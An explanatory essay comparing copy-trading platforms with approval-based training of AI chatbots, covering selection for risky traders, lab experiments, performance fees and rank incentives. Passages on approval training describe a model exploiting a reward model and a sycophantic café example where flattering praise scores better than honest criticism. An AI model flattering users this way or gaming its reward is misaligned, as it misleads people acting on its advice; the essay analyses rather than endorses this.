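# How an audience of imitators changes the risk taking of optimized agents

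## How copy trading and approval training work

Copy trading automatically repeats one person's trades, in proportion, in other people's accounts. The person whose trades others copy is the signal provider. A follower is anyone who subscribes to a signal provider, and a copier is a follower whose account repeats the trades. eToro, one of the largest platforms, launched its copying tool in 2010, and many other brokers now offer one. Tong and Preda, in *Trading on Social Trading Platforms*, describe the common design, which combines a public ranking of the most successful traders, software that copies them, and a share of the profits for those who do well.

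If a trader gains a thousand copiers overnight, the next trade might be bold for several reasons. The copiers may have picked someone who already took large risks, a selection effect that requires no change in the trader. The fees they bring might make a gamble more attractive than it was the day before. The trader might also behave differently in front of a crowd. Chatbots and other AI systems that developers train on human approval raise a similar question about how an audience affects risk taking, since part of their audience also acts on what they produce.

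### Copying a trader

Followers start with a list of traders, which *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) describes as ranked by return over the past month or year, or by percentage of profitable trades. Followers can filter the list by criteria such as country and market, and some platforms add a risk score.

The follower then picks a trader and an amount. On eToro the minimum is $200 per trader and the maximum $2 million, and one person can copy up to 100 traders. The platform first buys the follower a small version of the trader's current portfolio. It then repeats each new trade in proportion, without the follower having to confirm it. If the trader puts 10% of their equity into a position, a follower with $1,000 in the copy gets a $100 position. According to eToro's *Why copy top-performing traders?*, copying a trade typically takes less than a second.

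An eToro follower can stop copying almost as easily as they started. They can stop at any time, either selling everything or keeping the positions and managing them alone, and they can also pause the copy so that no new trades open. An automatic stop closes the whole copy if its value falls to a set level. The default is 40% of the amount invested, so a follower who never changes it can lose 60% before the copy closes.

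### What the signal provider earns

eToro pays its signal providers a share of copied assets. The terms have moved around. In 2015 Doering, Neumann and Paul (2015), in *A Primer on Social Trading Networks*, reported a payment based on the number of followers, up to $20,000 a month. By 2018 it was up to 2% a year of the money copying the trader. The current eToro rate is 1.5% a year, falling to 0.5% and then 0.25% on very large sums. Traders on the lowest tier get nothing. The next tier requires at least $50,000 of copied assets and pays between $250 and $500 a month.

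A thousand new copiers who each put in the $200 minimum would bring $200,000 and earn the trader $250 a month. But copiers often put in far more. eToro's most copied investor has 34,000 copiers who have put in a total of $307 million, or about $9,000 each, according to the British consumer organisation Which?. A thousand copiers of that size would be worth roughly $11,000 a month to a trader who had reached the tier above. eToro requires traders in the programme to keep a daily risk score of 7 or less out of 10, lose no more than 25% in a week and hold no more than half the portfolio in one position.

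Other platforms pay a commission on copied volume. Doering and colleagues put ZuluTrade's rate at about 0.005% of the amount traded, or 10 euros on trades of 200,000. The provider collects this whether the trades make or lose money, and can earn more by trading more often. On cTrader, which lets people copy traders across brokers, providers set their own fees within limits. cTrader caps the volume fee at $10 per million, charged once when a position opens and again when it closes (*Fees calculation*). Providers can add an annual management fee of up to 10% of the follower's equity.

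They can also charge a performance fee, which is a percentage of the follower's profit above a high-water mark, the highest value the account has reached. RoboForex's *How a Trader's commission is calculated* gives an example with a 10% fee. In the first period the follower's profit reaches $100 and the trader earns $10. In the second it reaches $150 and the trader earns $5 on the extra $50. Then it falls to $140 and the trader earns nothing. If it later rose to $160, the trader would earn a fee only on the $10 above $150. Because the trader never pays anything back, the fee can be a convex reward, meaning one that gains more from a good outcome than it loses from an equally bad one. cTrader's fees page gives a cap of 40%, though cTrader's *Copy trading* gives 30%. Since 4 July 2026 the platform has kept 30% of everything providers earn.

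Trading 212, a British investment app, lets users publish portfolios for others to copy. It doesn't pay the users who create them, so fees can't explain the risks they take.

How the trader is paid matters for the thousand copiers. Under a performance fee, profit on the next trade directly increases the trader's pay. A volume commission depends on how much the trader trades, and a share of assets depends mostly on whether copiers stay and new ones join.

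### Where the copiers go

Most traders never face this problem, because hardly anyone copies them. Apesteguia and colleagues collected the public rankings of four platforms in May 2018:

| Platform | Ranked traders | Traders with at least one copier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eToro | 193,701 | 2,417 | 1.25% |
| ZuluTrade | 36,416 | 460 | 1.26% |
| Tradeo | 4,686 | 53 | 1.13% |
| MetaTrader 4 | 3,376 | 294 | 8.71% |

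Even among traders who had copiers, a few had most of them. The top 5% of copied traders had 61% of all copier links on ZuluTrade and 93% on eToro, with the other two platforms in between. On eToro, about six in ten copied traders had exactly one copier.

Newer figures are incomplete. At the end of 2025, eToro had about 3.81 million funded accounts and just over 4,750 traders who could be copied, about one for every 800 accounts. This ratio isn't comparable with the 2018 share, because eToro now lets users copy only members of its programme, and some members have no copiers yet. But the trader with 34,000 copiers suggests that copiers are still heavily concentrated among the top traders.

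Traders who already have many copiers tend to attract more. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) studied 164,634 eToro traders over about six months of 2013. It estimated how the chance of copying someone depended on that person's number of copiers and their return over the last 30 days, and found coefficients of 15.68 for popularity and 0.34 for performance. Popularity was also a poor guide to performance, with an average correlation of 0.11 between the two. These data are old, but a tiny test by Which? in February 2026 points the same way. When ten beginners were asked to choose whom to copy, they gravitated to the most popular names, and half picked the man at the top. A trader may therefore gain a thousand copiers overnight just by appearing higher on a page.

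### Training a model on approval

Approval training means adjusting an AI model so that its outputs score higher with human raters, with users, or with another model that imitates their judgements. In the standard method, developers start with a language model that can already produce fluent text. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. Once the developers have enough of these comparisons, they fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. They usually fit it so that

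P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by one point, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points raises that to 88%. Only the gap between scores matters. The score measures how likely an answer is to win a comparison, which is a different thing from how much good it does the person who asked.

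The next stage is reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by a score. The chatbot answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers commonly include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the quantity they are trying to raise is

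average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters. A chatbot under enough pressure will find strange answers that the reward model overrates and that no rater would have liked.

Developers can also add direct user feedback to the score, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button under an answer, and measures of engagement, such as clicks, message counts and return visits. Ordinary users then become part of the audience alongside the hired raters, and the two groups may approve of different things. Raters typically follow written instructions about what makes a good answer, whereas users can press the button for any reason.

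Approval training also differs from copy trading in its timing. A trader can see the follower count jump and change the next trade. If a chatbot gains a thousand users overnight, its parameters don't change, and it will answer much as it did the day before unless something in the conversation indicates that its audience has grown. The new users' approval can change the model only when the developer trains it again.

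### Whose risk?

Risk taking means choosing options whose outcomes are more spread out, or that carry a larger chance of severe loss, for a given average outcome. When an agent has an audience, its choices involve two kinds of risk. Reward risk is uncertainty in what the agent itself receives, whether money or a score. Follower risk is uncertainty in what happens to the people who act on the agent's output. The two often don't rise and fall together.

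Suppose a signal provider's followers have $1 million in a strategy and pay a 20% performance fee. The strategy gains 2% in 99 months out of 100 and loses everything in the remaining one. In an ordinary month, the followers make $20,000 and pay the provider $4,000 of it. In the bad month, they lose $1 million and the provider earns no fee. The provider's income is therefore steady in almost every month, while the followers carry a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Nearly four out of five two-year records would show no such loss.

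A provider who puts their own savings in the strategy shares its losses, but that stake can be small compared with the followers' money. eToro's highest tier requires $100,000 of the trader's own equity and at least $10 million of other people's. Followers' risk can also grow without the provider making a trade. cTrader sizes each copied position by the ratio of the follower's equity to the provider's, so when a provider withdraws money, the platform automatically enlarges the followers' positions.

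Severe losses are common among traders who look worth copying, at least in the riskier markets. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, followed 10,395 accounts from the public leaderboard of Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where people trade with borrowed money. About one in four (2,621) blew up over eleven months from June 2025, meaning they fell more than 70% from their peak, mainly through trading losses, and failed to recover within 30 days. The count excludes days when the whole market crashed. Somebody might reasonably have copied these accounts, but how many had actual copiers is unknown. The right to leave at any time would have been weak protection for anyone relying on changes in these traders' behaviour as a warning, because 69% of the blow-ups Peng examined were not preceded by a gradual change.

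Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to spend their savings on opening a café and asks for an opinion. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings. Almost every rater would give the praise a 7 out of 10, while half would give the criticism a 9 and the other half, who found it discouraging, a 4. Praise then earns the model a more predictable score and a higher average (7 rather than 6.5), but a user who signs the lease because of it risks losing their savings. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can therefore combine low reward risk with high follower risk.

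The link between the two risks is also weaker in the café example than in copy trading. A signal provider who ruins the followers eventually loses the income earned on their copied assets. Raters give their verdict before the café opens, so it can't reflect how the café does.

### Which users are imitators?

In *Copy trading*, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, classes the service as portfolio management when trades go through with no manual input from the account holder. If the client has to confirm each trade, the service falls outside that category, but the signals may count as investment advice. Trading 212, for example, notifies users when the original investor changes a portfolio and lets them choose whether to accept the change.

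Most people who consult a chatbot are like a copy-trading client who confirms each trade, in that they read the answer and then decide. Those who follow its recommendation are imitators in the strict sense, and so are people who copy the output itself, like a programmer who pastes suggested code into a product and runs it. How imitators fare depends on the quality of the output. A hired rater who compares two answers about cafés without owning a café isn't imitating anything, and neither is someone who gives a thumbs-up to a funny poem. For the purposes of risk, they are only an approving audience.

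On trading platforms, a signal provider can be an AI. cTrader, for example, lets providers run automated programs on the accounts that others copy. eToro, which has an AI assistant, warns shareholders in its annual report for 2025 that users may rely on trade suggestions from its AI features. It also lists the risk that outside applications on its platform could all trade in the same direction at once.

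Copiers show their approval of a trader by putting money into copying the trader's positions, so anyone whose approval counts can also lose money. In approval training, the raters who shape the model are often not the people who take its advice, perhaps a year later.

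## Why copying the best results selects for risk

Suppose a platform has 200 traders. A hundred are cautious, with monthly returns that average 1% and have a standard deviation of 2%. The other hundred are bold, with monthly returns that average 0% and have a standard deviation of 10%. Returns are independent and normally distributed, and no trader knows that anyone is watching. At the end of the month, the platform ranks everyone by return, and followers copy whoever comes first.

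The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For each group, then,

expected return of the group's leader ≈ mean + 2.5 × standard deviation

The top cautious trader should return about 6% (1 + 2.5 × 2) and the top bold trader about 25% (0 + 2.5 × 10). The chance that a cautious trader comes first overall is less than one in a billion. So the copiers follow a bold trader, whose good month was luck. Next month they can expect to make 0%, compared with 1% if they had copied any of the cautious traders. They also have a 16% chance of losing more than a tenth of their money that month, which would almost never happen with a cautious trader.

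This is a pure selection effect. No trader did anything differently, yet more money is now riding on a risky strategy.

### How far the example stretches

A bigger platform makes the problem worse. With a thousand traders in each group the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 3.2, and with ten thousand to 3.9. Each extra unit adds 10 points to the bold leader's return and only 2 to the cautious leader's. (Best-of-N selection in AI training, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, relies on the same arithmetic.)

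Bold traders don't need to be common to come first. With only ten of them against 100 cautious ones, a bold trader would still lead in about 96% of months, and a single bold trader would lead in about 27%. The assumption that traders' results are independent matters more than the number of bold traders. If all hundred bold traders held the same position, their results would be identical, so they would top the table only as often as a single bold trader, in about 27% of months, and sit at the bottom in many others. Real traders often crowd into the same few markets, so their results are probably somewhere between independent and identical.

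A longer record helps, but only slowly. Averaging over T months divides each standard deviation by √T, so the two leaders would show the same average return when

1 + 2.5 × 2/√T = 2.5 × 10/√T

which gives √T = 20, or 400 months. That's more than 33 years, and platforms typically rank traders on the past month or year.

Changing the measure works much faster. The Sharpe ratio is a trader's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the trader's returns. If the safe investment pays nothing, the cautious traders have a true monthly ratio of 0.5 and the bold traders a ratio of 0. Ranking by this ratio on a year of data would usually put a cautious trader first. But the ratio can easily miss tail risk. The strategy described earlier, with its steady 2% gains and rare total loss, would beat all 200 traders in most years.

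Filtering traders by risk score is another partial remedy. Apesteguia and colleagues point out that a platform with hundreds of thousands of traders will have many in every risk category, and the biggest risk takers in each category are still likely to dominate that category's ranking.

The example also assumes that the extra risk earns nothing. If the bold traders averaged 2% a month, copying the leader would raise the copiers' expected return as well as their risk, and some of them might be happy with that. The ranking selects for risk in both cases, but whether the copiers are worse off depends on how much the risk earns and how much of it they can bear.

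### An experiment with a copy button

All this assumes that people copy whoever is at the top. Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in a 2017 experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student first picked one of four coin-flip lotteries, which gave a rough measure of how much risk they liked. Then they chose one of four assets, each with a starting price of 100, and had up to 40 periods in which to sell it. They could simulate the assets as often as they wanted beforehand.

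The price of asset A never changed. The price of each other asset was equally likely to rise or fall in each period, unless the asset crashed, in which case its price dropped to 50 and stayed there. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Asset | Rise | Fall | Chance of a crash in each period | Average final price if held throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 5% | 4% | 0 | 122 |
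| C | 5.5% | 3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | 10% | 3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D is a lot like the bold traders. If held throughout, it has a lower average than B or C, and only about a one in five chance of getting through all 40 periods without a crash. But those lucky enough to avoid a crash end up with 396 on average. People who hold D should therefore be common near both the top and the bottom of a list ranked by profit.

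The students made the asset choice twice, and the treatments differed only in the second round. Eighty students got no new information. Another 48 saw a list of those 80 students' first-round assets and profits, ranked by profit from highest to lowest. The remaining 48 saw the same list with a copy button next to each entry. Pressing the button gave them that person's second-round earnings, which they couldn't see in advance.

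Seventeen of the 48 students with a button copied someone. Twelve of them picked the top earner, and 15 picked someone who had held D. Only 12 of the 80 people on the list had held D, so 88% of the copiers chose from 15% of the list.

| Group | On D in round 1 | On D in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No information (80) | 12 (15%) | 26 (32.5%) |
| Ranked list (48) | 11 (23%) | 23 (48%) |
| Ranked list and copy button (48) | 15 (31%) | 31 (65%) |

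Of the 31 students in the bottom right corner, 16 chose D themselves and 15 copied someone who had held it. The second-round choices in the 2018 working paper match the counts in *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2019), prepared for the published version.

The usual comparison, 65% against 32.5%, overstates the effect, because the students who later got a copy button were already twice as likely as those given no information to hold D in the first round, before they had seen any list. From the first round to the second, D's share rose by 17.5 points with no information, 25 points with the list and 33 points with the list and button. The list therefore added about 8 points, and the list and button together added about 16, roughly half of what the second-round figures suggest. The evidence that the button adds anything to the list is even weaker. The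 second-round gap between those two groups is eight students, and a simple comparison of the proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10.

The result on whom students chose to copy is very lopsided, and it doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Some of the copiers may not have seen how badly D could turn out. In the group with the button, 29% of students looked only at the top five entries, compared with 4% of those who had the list alone, and students who stopped there were somewhat more likely to copy. Students who had picked safer lotteries were also somewhat more likely to copy, though with 48 people this pattern is only weakly significant in two of the three analyses. If it holds up, the people who copy are often those who least want the risk they are copying.

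### What happened to the copiers

The students who copied someone did well. The group with the button earned the most on average, mainly because the top earner switched to B in the second round and made a good profit. Twelve students had chosen to copy this person, who had a record of holding D, and so they ended up with B. Their twelve payoffs all came from a single draw, and a different draw could have left the group in last place.

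The switch also shows that a risky record doesn't guarantee risky behaviour later. Of the 12 people on the list who had held D in the first round, four moved to B or C in the second. In the example of the 200 traders, a bold trader always stays bold. If real traders change strategy as often as these students did, people who copy the leader will still tend to take on extra risk, but less than the leader's record suggests.

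Apesteguia and colleagues argue that the lucky payoff doesn't make copying a good decision, since the copiers couldn't have known about it. In 2018 they concluded that copy trading reduces welfare when welfare is judged before anyone knows the outcome. That claim is missing from the abstract of the version published in 2020, where they conclude only that copy trading leads to excessive risk taking. Even that conclusion depends on how you measure the amount of risk the students wanted. The lotteries implied that 3 of the 176 students should choose D, but 38 chose it in the first round, when they saw no list. Either the lotteries were a poor measure of how much risk the students wanted in a market, or many students were making mistakes before any social influence began.

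The people on the list had taken part in earlier sessions. They earned nothing for being copied and didn't know it would happen, so being copied gave them no reason to take more risk. The experiment therefore tests copiers and can't show how a signal provider would react to them.

### Imitating the lucky

The ranked list also seems to have affected students who copied nobody. Those who saw the list and chose D for themselves held on for about 21 periods on average, compared with 11 for those who saw no list, and they sold at higher prices. Seeing other people's winnings may have made them hope for more.

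Two older experiments found something similar without a copy button. In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2009) had people make a risky decision after seeing what others had done with the same problem. Luck affected everyone's results, and earlier participants appeared in order of success, according to the 2007 working-paper version. Imitating the most successful person was the rule that best described people's behaviour, although it wasn't the best strategy in any of the tasks. Imitation also made them look more risk seeking than people who hadn't seen anyone else's choices.

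Someone may copy the winner because they believe the winner knew something, even if they have no taste for risk themselves. If the winner was mostly lucky, the imitator takes on the same risk without learning anything useful.

Experienced investors, who may be harder to influence than students, also respond to winners. In one online experiment, 807 experienced retail investors traded a simulated stock for two rounds of a little over three minutes each. Between rounds, some saw the results of three other participants who had earned a great deal. In the second round, these investors kept more of their money in the stock than the others did, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and traded a larger total volume. They earned about as much as the others but were less satisfied with their performance. Participants could not copy the top performers, so the extra risk came from their own decisions.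 This is a different route to risk than selection, although the same list of winners could produce both on a real platform.

### What followers choose on real platforms

Luck can still attract copiers on eToro, even though the top result may seem to have less pull there than in the laboratory. Popularity drew copiers far more than recent returns did, but a trader who became popular after a lucky month can keep attracting copiers after the returns fade. Joseph and colleagues also found that a trader's past performance didn't predict later performance, much as in the example of the 200 traders.

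Among people who sometimes copied, copied trades lost 0.61% on average, while the trades they made on their own lost 0.07%. People who never copied gained 0.01%. These figures are consistent with copiers chasing luck, but they don't show that the copied traders took more risk, because average returns don't measure how widely returns varied.

In a platform simulation by Joseph and colleagues, everyone does better when copiers pay more attention to performance and less to popularity, which seems to contradict the argument here. The simulated traders have short spells of good or bad results, so someone who copies a recent winner can benefit from the rest of a good spell. If returns have no such spells, chasing performance only leads copiers to traders who took risks and got lucky. Whether returns have these spells probably varies from market to market.

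If copiers often pick people who were taking large risks all along, many collapses should come without any visible change in behaviour first. Most of the blow-ups Peng studied were sudden in this way, and a change in behaviour came before the losses in only 9% of them. The sudden blow-ups include traders who had always been reckless and people who made a single outsized trade. Peng doesn't separate the two groups, so the result is consistent with copiers picking risk-takers but doesn't prove it.

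The best evidence against this selection for risk comes from Hull and Qi's *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, which studied about 32,000 users and 5.7 million trades on a social trading platform in Scandinavia and Finland from 2014 to early 2023. Traders who had performed better or traded more often had more followers. But the most popular type was the "long-term rational" investor, who buys and holds while balancing return against risk. "Fanatics", who stick to their own views, came second, and rational short-term traders were less popular.

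The platform automatically made new users follow certain investors, which allowed Hull and Qi to separate the investors' influence from tastes they already shared with their followers. Following an investor raised the overlap in holdings by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Followers picked up index funds from the investor, but not leveraged products, which magnify gains and losses.

These followers might be more careful than the students in Heidelberg for two reasons. First, the platform rated its users by Sharpe ratio, and Hull and Qi report that people tended to follow investors with high ratios. As the arithmetic above suggests, such a rating can favour cautious traders. Second, the platform notified followers of each trade and let them decide whether to make it, so they could buy the index fund and skip the leveraged bet, whereas an account that copies automatically would make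 both trades.

The "long-term rational" label may be unreliable because a language model assigned it from the short biographies users wrote about themselves, and people who call themselves patient investors can still trade recklessly. Hull and Qi also couldn't see how much money went into each trade, so they treated every holding as the same size. A portfolio with nearly everything in one stock would look the same as an evenly divided one.

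### When seeing other people's portfolios lowers risk

Information about other traders can even make people more careful. In *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2014) set up markets of ten traders and two assets. Shares in an ice-cream maker paid 100 if the weather was hot and nothing if it was cold, and shares in a glove maker did the reverse. Hot and cold weather were equally likely. Each trader began with ten shares of one kind, which would pay either 1,000 or nothing, and could trade to get closer to five of each, which would always pay 500.

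In some of the markets, traders could see four others' portfolios while they traded. By the end of the experiment, these markets had 36% less avoidable risk than markets without the information, and earnings varied 34% less. Traders who saw others' portfolios also became more risk averse on a separate test.

Two features of this market probably help explain the difference from Heidelberg. Extra risk earned nothing on average, and a trader could remove it by balancing the two assets. The display also gave each portfolio's payoff in both kinds of weather, so traders could see a lopsided portfolio's possible loss next to its possible gain. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that seeing outcomes that didn't happen may have made the safer portfolios stand out. By contrast, the Heidelberg list showed only a large profit for someone who had held D and escaped a crash.

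Baghestanian and colleagues also tried marking individual traders on the display. Traders took the least risk when the display marked each round's lowest earner. When it marked the highest earner instead, they took about as much risk as in the markets where they couldn't see anyone else's portfolio.

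## When rewards from followers make extra risk pay

The people on the Heidelberg list earned nothing when someone copied them, so they had no reason to take extra risk to attract copiers. A signal provider who collects fees may have such a reason, and its strength depends on how the fee is structured.

A performance fee is a convex reward because the provider shares in the profits but not in the losses. Suppose a provider earns 10% of the gains on 1,000,000 euros of copied money. If the portfolio changes by G euros, then

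fee = 10% × max(G, 0)

where max(G, 0) is the gain if there is one and zero otherwise.

The provider can take a sure gain of 1% or an even bet that either gains or loses 10%. The sure gain earns the followers 10,000 euros before fees, and the provider gets a fee of 1,000. The bet earns the followers nothing on average before fees, but the provider gets a fee of 10,000 if it wins and nothing if it loses, or 5,000 on average. If the provider takes the bet, the followers' average result after fees goes from a gain of 9,000 to a loss of 5,000, which makes them 14,000 worse off. The provider gets 4,000 of that, and the other 10,000 is the sure gain that was given up for the bet.

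A wider bet raises the average fee because the winning fee grows, while the losing fee can't fall below zero. An even bet on gaining or losing x% earns the provider 500x euros on average, so doubling x doubles the average fee.

| Choice | Fee if it succeeds | Average fee | Followers' average result after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | +9,000 |
| Even bet on ±2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
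| Even bet on ±10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Even bet on ±20% | 20,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

A provider who cared only about the average fee would prefer any even bet larger than ±2% to the sure gain. The size of the loss wouldn't matter. A coin flip between a gain of 10% and a loss of 30% also pays the provider 5,000 on average, although followers lose an average of 100,000 before fees.

Providers have more reason to care about losses when their own money is in the portfolio. If a provider has E euros of savings in the same strategy, the sure gain adds 0.01E to their income and the ±10% bet adds nothing on average. The provider then earns 1,000 + 0.01E euros from the sure gain and an average of 5,000 from the bet, so the sure gain is better only if E is above 400,000 euros. A provider who dislikes risk would prefer the sure gain at a smaller stake, but 400,000 euros is a lot of money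 for a private trader.

### What a loss costs later

The example so far ends after one bet. Suppose instead that a loss would end the provider's career, and that staying in business is worth V euros to them. V is the provider's continuation value. Caution earns 1,000 and keeps V for certain, while the bet earns 5,000 on average and keeps V half the time. Caution wins when

1,000 + V > 5,000 + V/2

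which means V must be above 8,000 euros. If the provider makes this choice once a month and expects to earn 1,000 a month by being careful, a bit more than eight further months in business is enough.

Eight thousand euros isn't much, so a valuable reputation can be a strong restraint. A provider with a long record and loyal followers has far more than that to lose, while a newcomer with hardly any followers may have almost nothing to lose, so the same fee could make the first careful and the second reckless. Reputation is a weaker restraint when the loss is unlikely. If a risky strategy paid an extra 1,000 euros a month but had a 1% chance of ruin each month, the reputation would have to be worth more than 100,000 euros before caution paid.

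The restraint also depends on whether the provider can start again. If a fresh start is worth R, the provider loses only V − R when a bet fails, so caution is the better choice only when V − R is above 8,000. If a new portfolio is worth as much to the provider as the failed one was, the restraint disappears.

Starting again is easy on wikifolio, a German platform. According to Oehler and Schneider's *Social trading: do signal providers trigger gambling?*, private traders there can run up to eight portfolios at once and close any of them at any time. Suppose a trader opens eight and makes three independent bets in each, every bet equally likely to gain or lose 10%. There's a 66% chance that at least one portfolio wins all three bets, for a gain of 33%. The trader can then close the others. Closed portfolios stay on the trader's profile, where a careful follower could find them, but they no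 longer appear in the platform's search.

There is only weak evidence that providers respond to this. *The higher you fly, the harder you try not to fall* (Scheckenbach, Wimmer and Dorfleitner, 2021) examined whether wikifolio providers take more risk in one portfolio when they have others to fall back on. The full text is a chapter of Scheckenbach's dissertation, *Behavioral and environmental aspects of digital finance applications* (2021). Providers with more portfolios open to followers' money took slightly more risk in each, but the association disappeared after the researchers controlled for year and month. A portfolio also tended to be riskier in weeks when the provider's portfolios had very different returns, but this measure includes the portfolio itself, so some of the association is true by construction.

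### Why option-like pay can make people careful

A performance fee resembles a call option, which lets its holder collect whatever an asset is worth above a set level without covering any shortfall. Such pay doesn't necessarily lead people to gamble. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out what a risk-averse manager would do if paid with a call option on the assets they controlled.

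As you'd expect, the manager's chosen volatility rises without limit as the value of the assets falls towards zero, since there is nothing left to protect. In some other situations, though, the manager chooses less volatility than when trading their own money. Giving the manager more options lowers volatility further.

This is because an option magnifies changes in the portfolio. Suppose a portfolio is up 3% for the year and the provider collects the fee in December. If the gain falls to 2%, the followers lose about 1% of their money, but the provider loses a third of the year's fee. A provider who lives on that fee might well take less risk for the rest of the year.

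Dislike of risk would rarely change the choice in the first example, because the provider would have to prefer a certain 1,000 euros to an even chance of 10,000. It matters more when the bets are closer in value. The timing of the fee also matters. Wikifolio deducts it as soon as a portfolio reaches a new high, as Scheckenbach points out, so a provider there never has a large uncollected fee to protect.

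Company executives often receive share options, and research is mixed on whether these make them take more risk. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* cites several studies that link more options to more volatile share prices. It also cites work arguing that options can make executives more cautious when most of their wealth depends on one company.

### Only the top of the list

A provider's reward can be convex even if the fee isn't. For example, eToro currently pays traders 1.5% a year on all but very large sums of copied assets. With $1 million of copiers' money, a 10% gain raises the trader's yearly pay by $1,500 and a 10% loss lowers it by the same amount, so the fee alone doesn't reward a wider spread of returns.

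Now suppose copiers react to the trader's results. A win lifts the trader onto the first page of the ranking and attracts another $1 million, while a loss drives away half the money. After a win, the trader earns 1.5% of $2.1 million, or $31,500 a year. After a loss, the trader earns 1.5% of $450,000, or $6,750. The average is about $19,100, compared with $15,150 for a sure gain of 1% that copiers don't react to.

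Rank has this effect because people look mostly at the top of a list. A trader in 900th place gains few followers by moving up to 500th and loses few by dropping to 1,500th, so only a very large gain would make a difference. A trader already on the first page has a lot to lose from a bad month and less to gain from a good one. Rewards for rank should therefore push traders who are behind towards risk, and may make the leaders more careful.

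Experiments support the first half of that prediction. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments in which finance professionals and students made investment decisions. In both groups, people who were behind took more risk when their pay depended on rank. Professionals also did so when they saw a ranking that had no effect on their pay, so rank itself seems to be a reward for professionals.

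Mutual funds offer a rough test outside the laboratory. Funds that were doing badly took more risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not afterwards, according to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010). Over the same period, investors' money became less responsive to very high returns, so late gains brought in less new money. The timing fits the theory, although other things in the industry may also have changed around 2000. Using confidential supervisory data, Andrews and Gadgil found strong evidence that hedge fund managers shift risk in ways that would help them reach benchmarks and attract investors (*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, 2024).

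### Lottery-like stocks on wikifolio

Providers on wikifolio face both kinds of convexity. When they open a portfolio, they set a performance fee of between 5% and 30% of gains above a high-water mark, and they receive at most half of it. A provider who sets a 20% fee can earn up to 10% of the gains, as in the first example. At the end of each year, the platform resets the mark to the portfolio's current value. By default, it ranks portfolios by a points system with twelve criteria, which include risk as well as return. Users can also sort by 14 other measures, half of which are past returns over different periods.

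The provider's portfolio is virtual, and trading in it costs nothing. Followers buy a certificate whose price tracks the portfolio. When the price falls, the provider loses money only if he or she has also bought the certificate.

Oehler and Schneider used this platform to study gambling. They collected data up to February 2019 and kept the 24,101 portfolios with at least six months of history. They counted a stock as lottery-like if its price was in the lower half of the stocks available on the platform and its volatility and skewness were both in the upper half, after excluding movements that the wider market could explain. Positive skewness means that a stock has a small chance of a very large gain. Each month they divided the portfolios into ten groups by past return and looked at what the providers traded next.

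Providers near the top and bottom of the ranking made a larger share of their trades in lottery-like stocks than those in the middle. Stocks with low volatility and low skewness showed the reverse pattern. The results were similar when Oehler and Schneider defined lottery-like stocks by their largest recent daily gains.

A high share of trades in lottery-like stocks doesn't necessarily mean a risky portfolio, because sales count as much as purchases. So Oehler and Schneider also subtracted each portfolio's sales of these stocks from its purchases. The U-shape disappears on this measure. The worse a portfolio had done compared with others, the larger its net holdings tended to be. The result was clearer for the number of trades than for their value, where it wasn't significant in every version of the analysis.

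The net holdings fit the idea that people who are behind gamble to catch up. The leaders' larger share of lottery-like trades is harder to explain by rank, since leaders should want to protect their position. Oehler and Schneider suggest that success makes them overconfident. But the leaders didn't have larger net holdings of lottery-like stocks, so they may just be trading in and out of them more often.

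The U could arise even if no provider responds to rank. Providers who always trade lottery-like stocks will often have extreme returns, so they'll tend to be near the top or the bottom one month and still be trading the same kind of stock the next. Oehler and Schneider partly deal with this problem by comparing each portfolio with itself over time, and the U remains. The comparison removes lasting differences between providers, but a provider who speculates for several months and then stops could still produce the same pattern.

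The result on net holdings has a similar weakness, because net holdings count every purchase since the portfolio opened, including those made before the bad month. Earlier research had found that lottery-like stocks tend to underperform, so a provider might be near the bottom because they had already bought many of them.

Ranks were not randomly assigned, and the data leave out providers who had closed all their portfolios and left, most of whom had probably done badly. The study understates gambling among the lowest-ranked providers if those who left did so after failed gambles, but it may overstate it if they gave up without gambling.

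Providers who had put their own money into their portfolios traded a higher share of lottery-like stocks than other providers did, so a personal stake is a poor sign of caution. The stake may often be too small to make them careful, since the label only shows that they have invested some minimum amount. Providers who love speculative stocks may also be the most eager to buy their own portfolios. The finding doesn't show that requiring a stake would increase risk.

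Higher fees were also associated with more lottery-like trading, though the association was not significant in every version. Here too, providers set their own fees, and a provider who plans to gamble has a good reason to charge a high fee.

A related study suggests that performance fees aren't the whole explanation. *Competition for visibility* (Schneider and Oehler, 2021) found a similar U-shape in currency trading, where the lottery-like assets were currency pairs with extreme recent daily returns. The providers were on ZuluTrade, according to Schneider's 2023 dissertation, *Gambling Behavior of Private Investors in Financial Markets*, which includes the study. If ZuluTrade was still paying them by trading volume, as Doering and colleagues described in 2015, they received no share of profits that could reward extra risk. They still needed to be visible to attract followers.

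### Near the high-water mark

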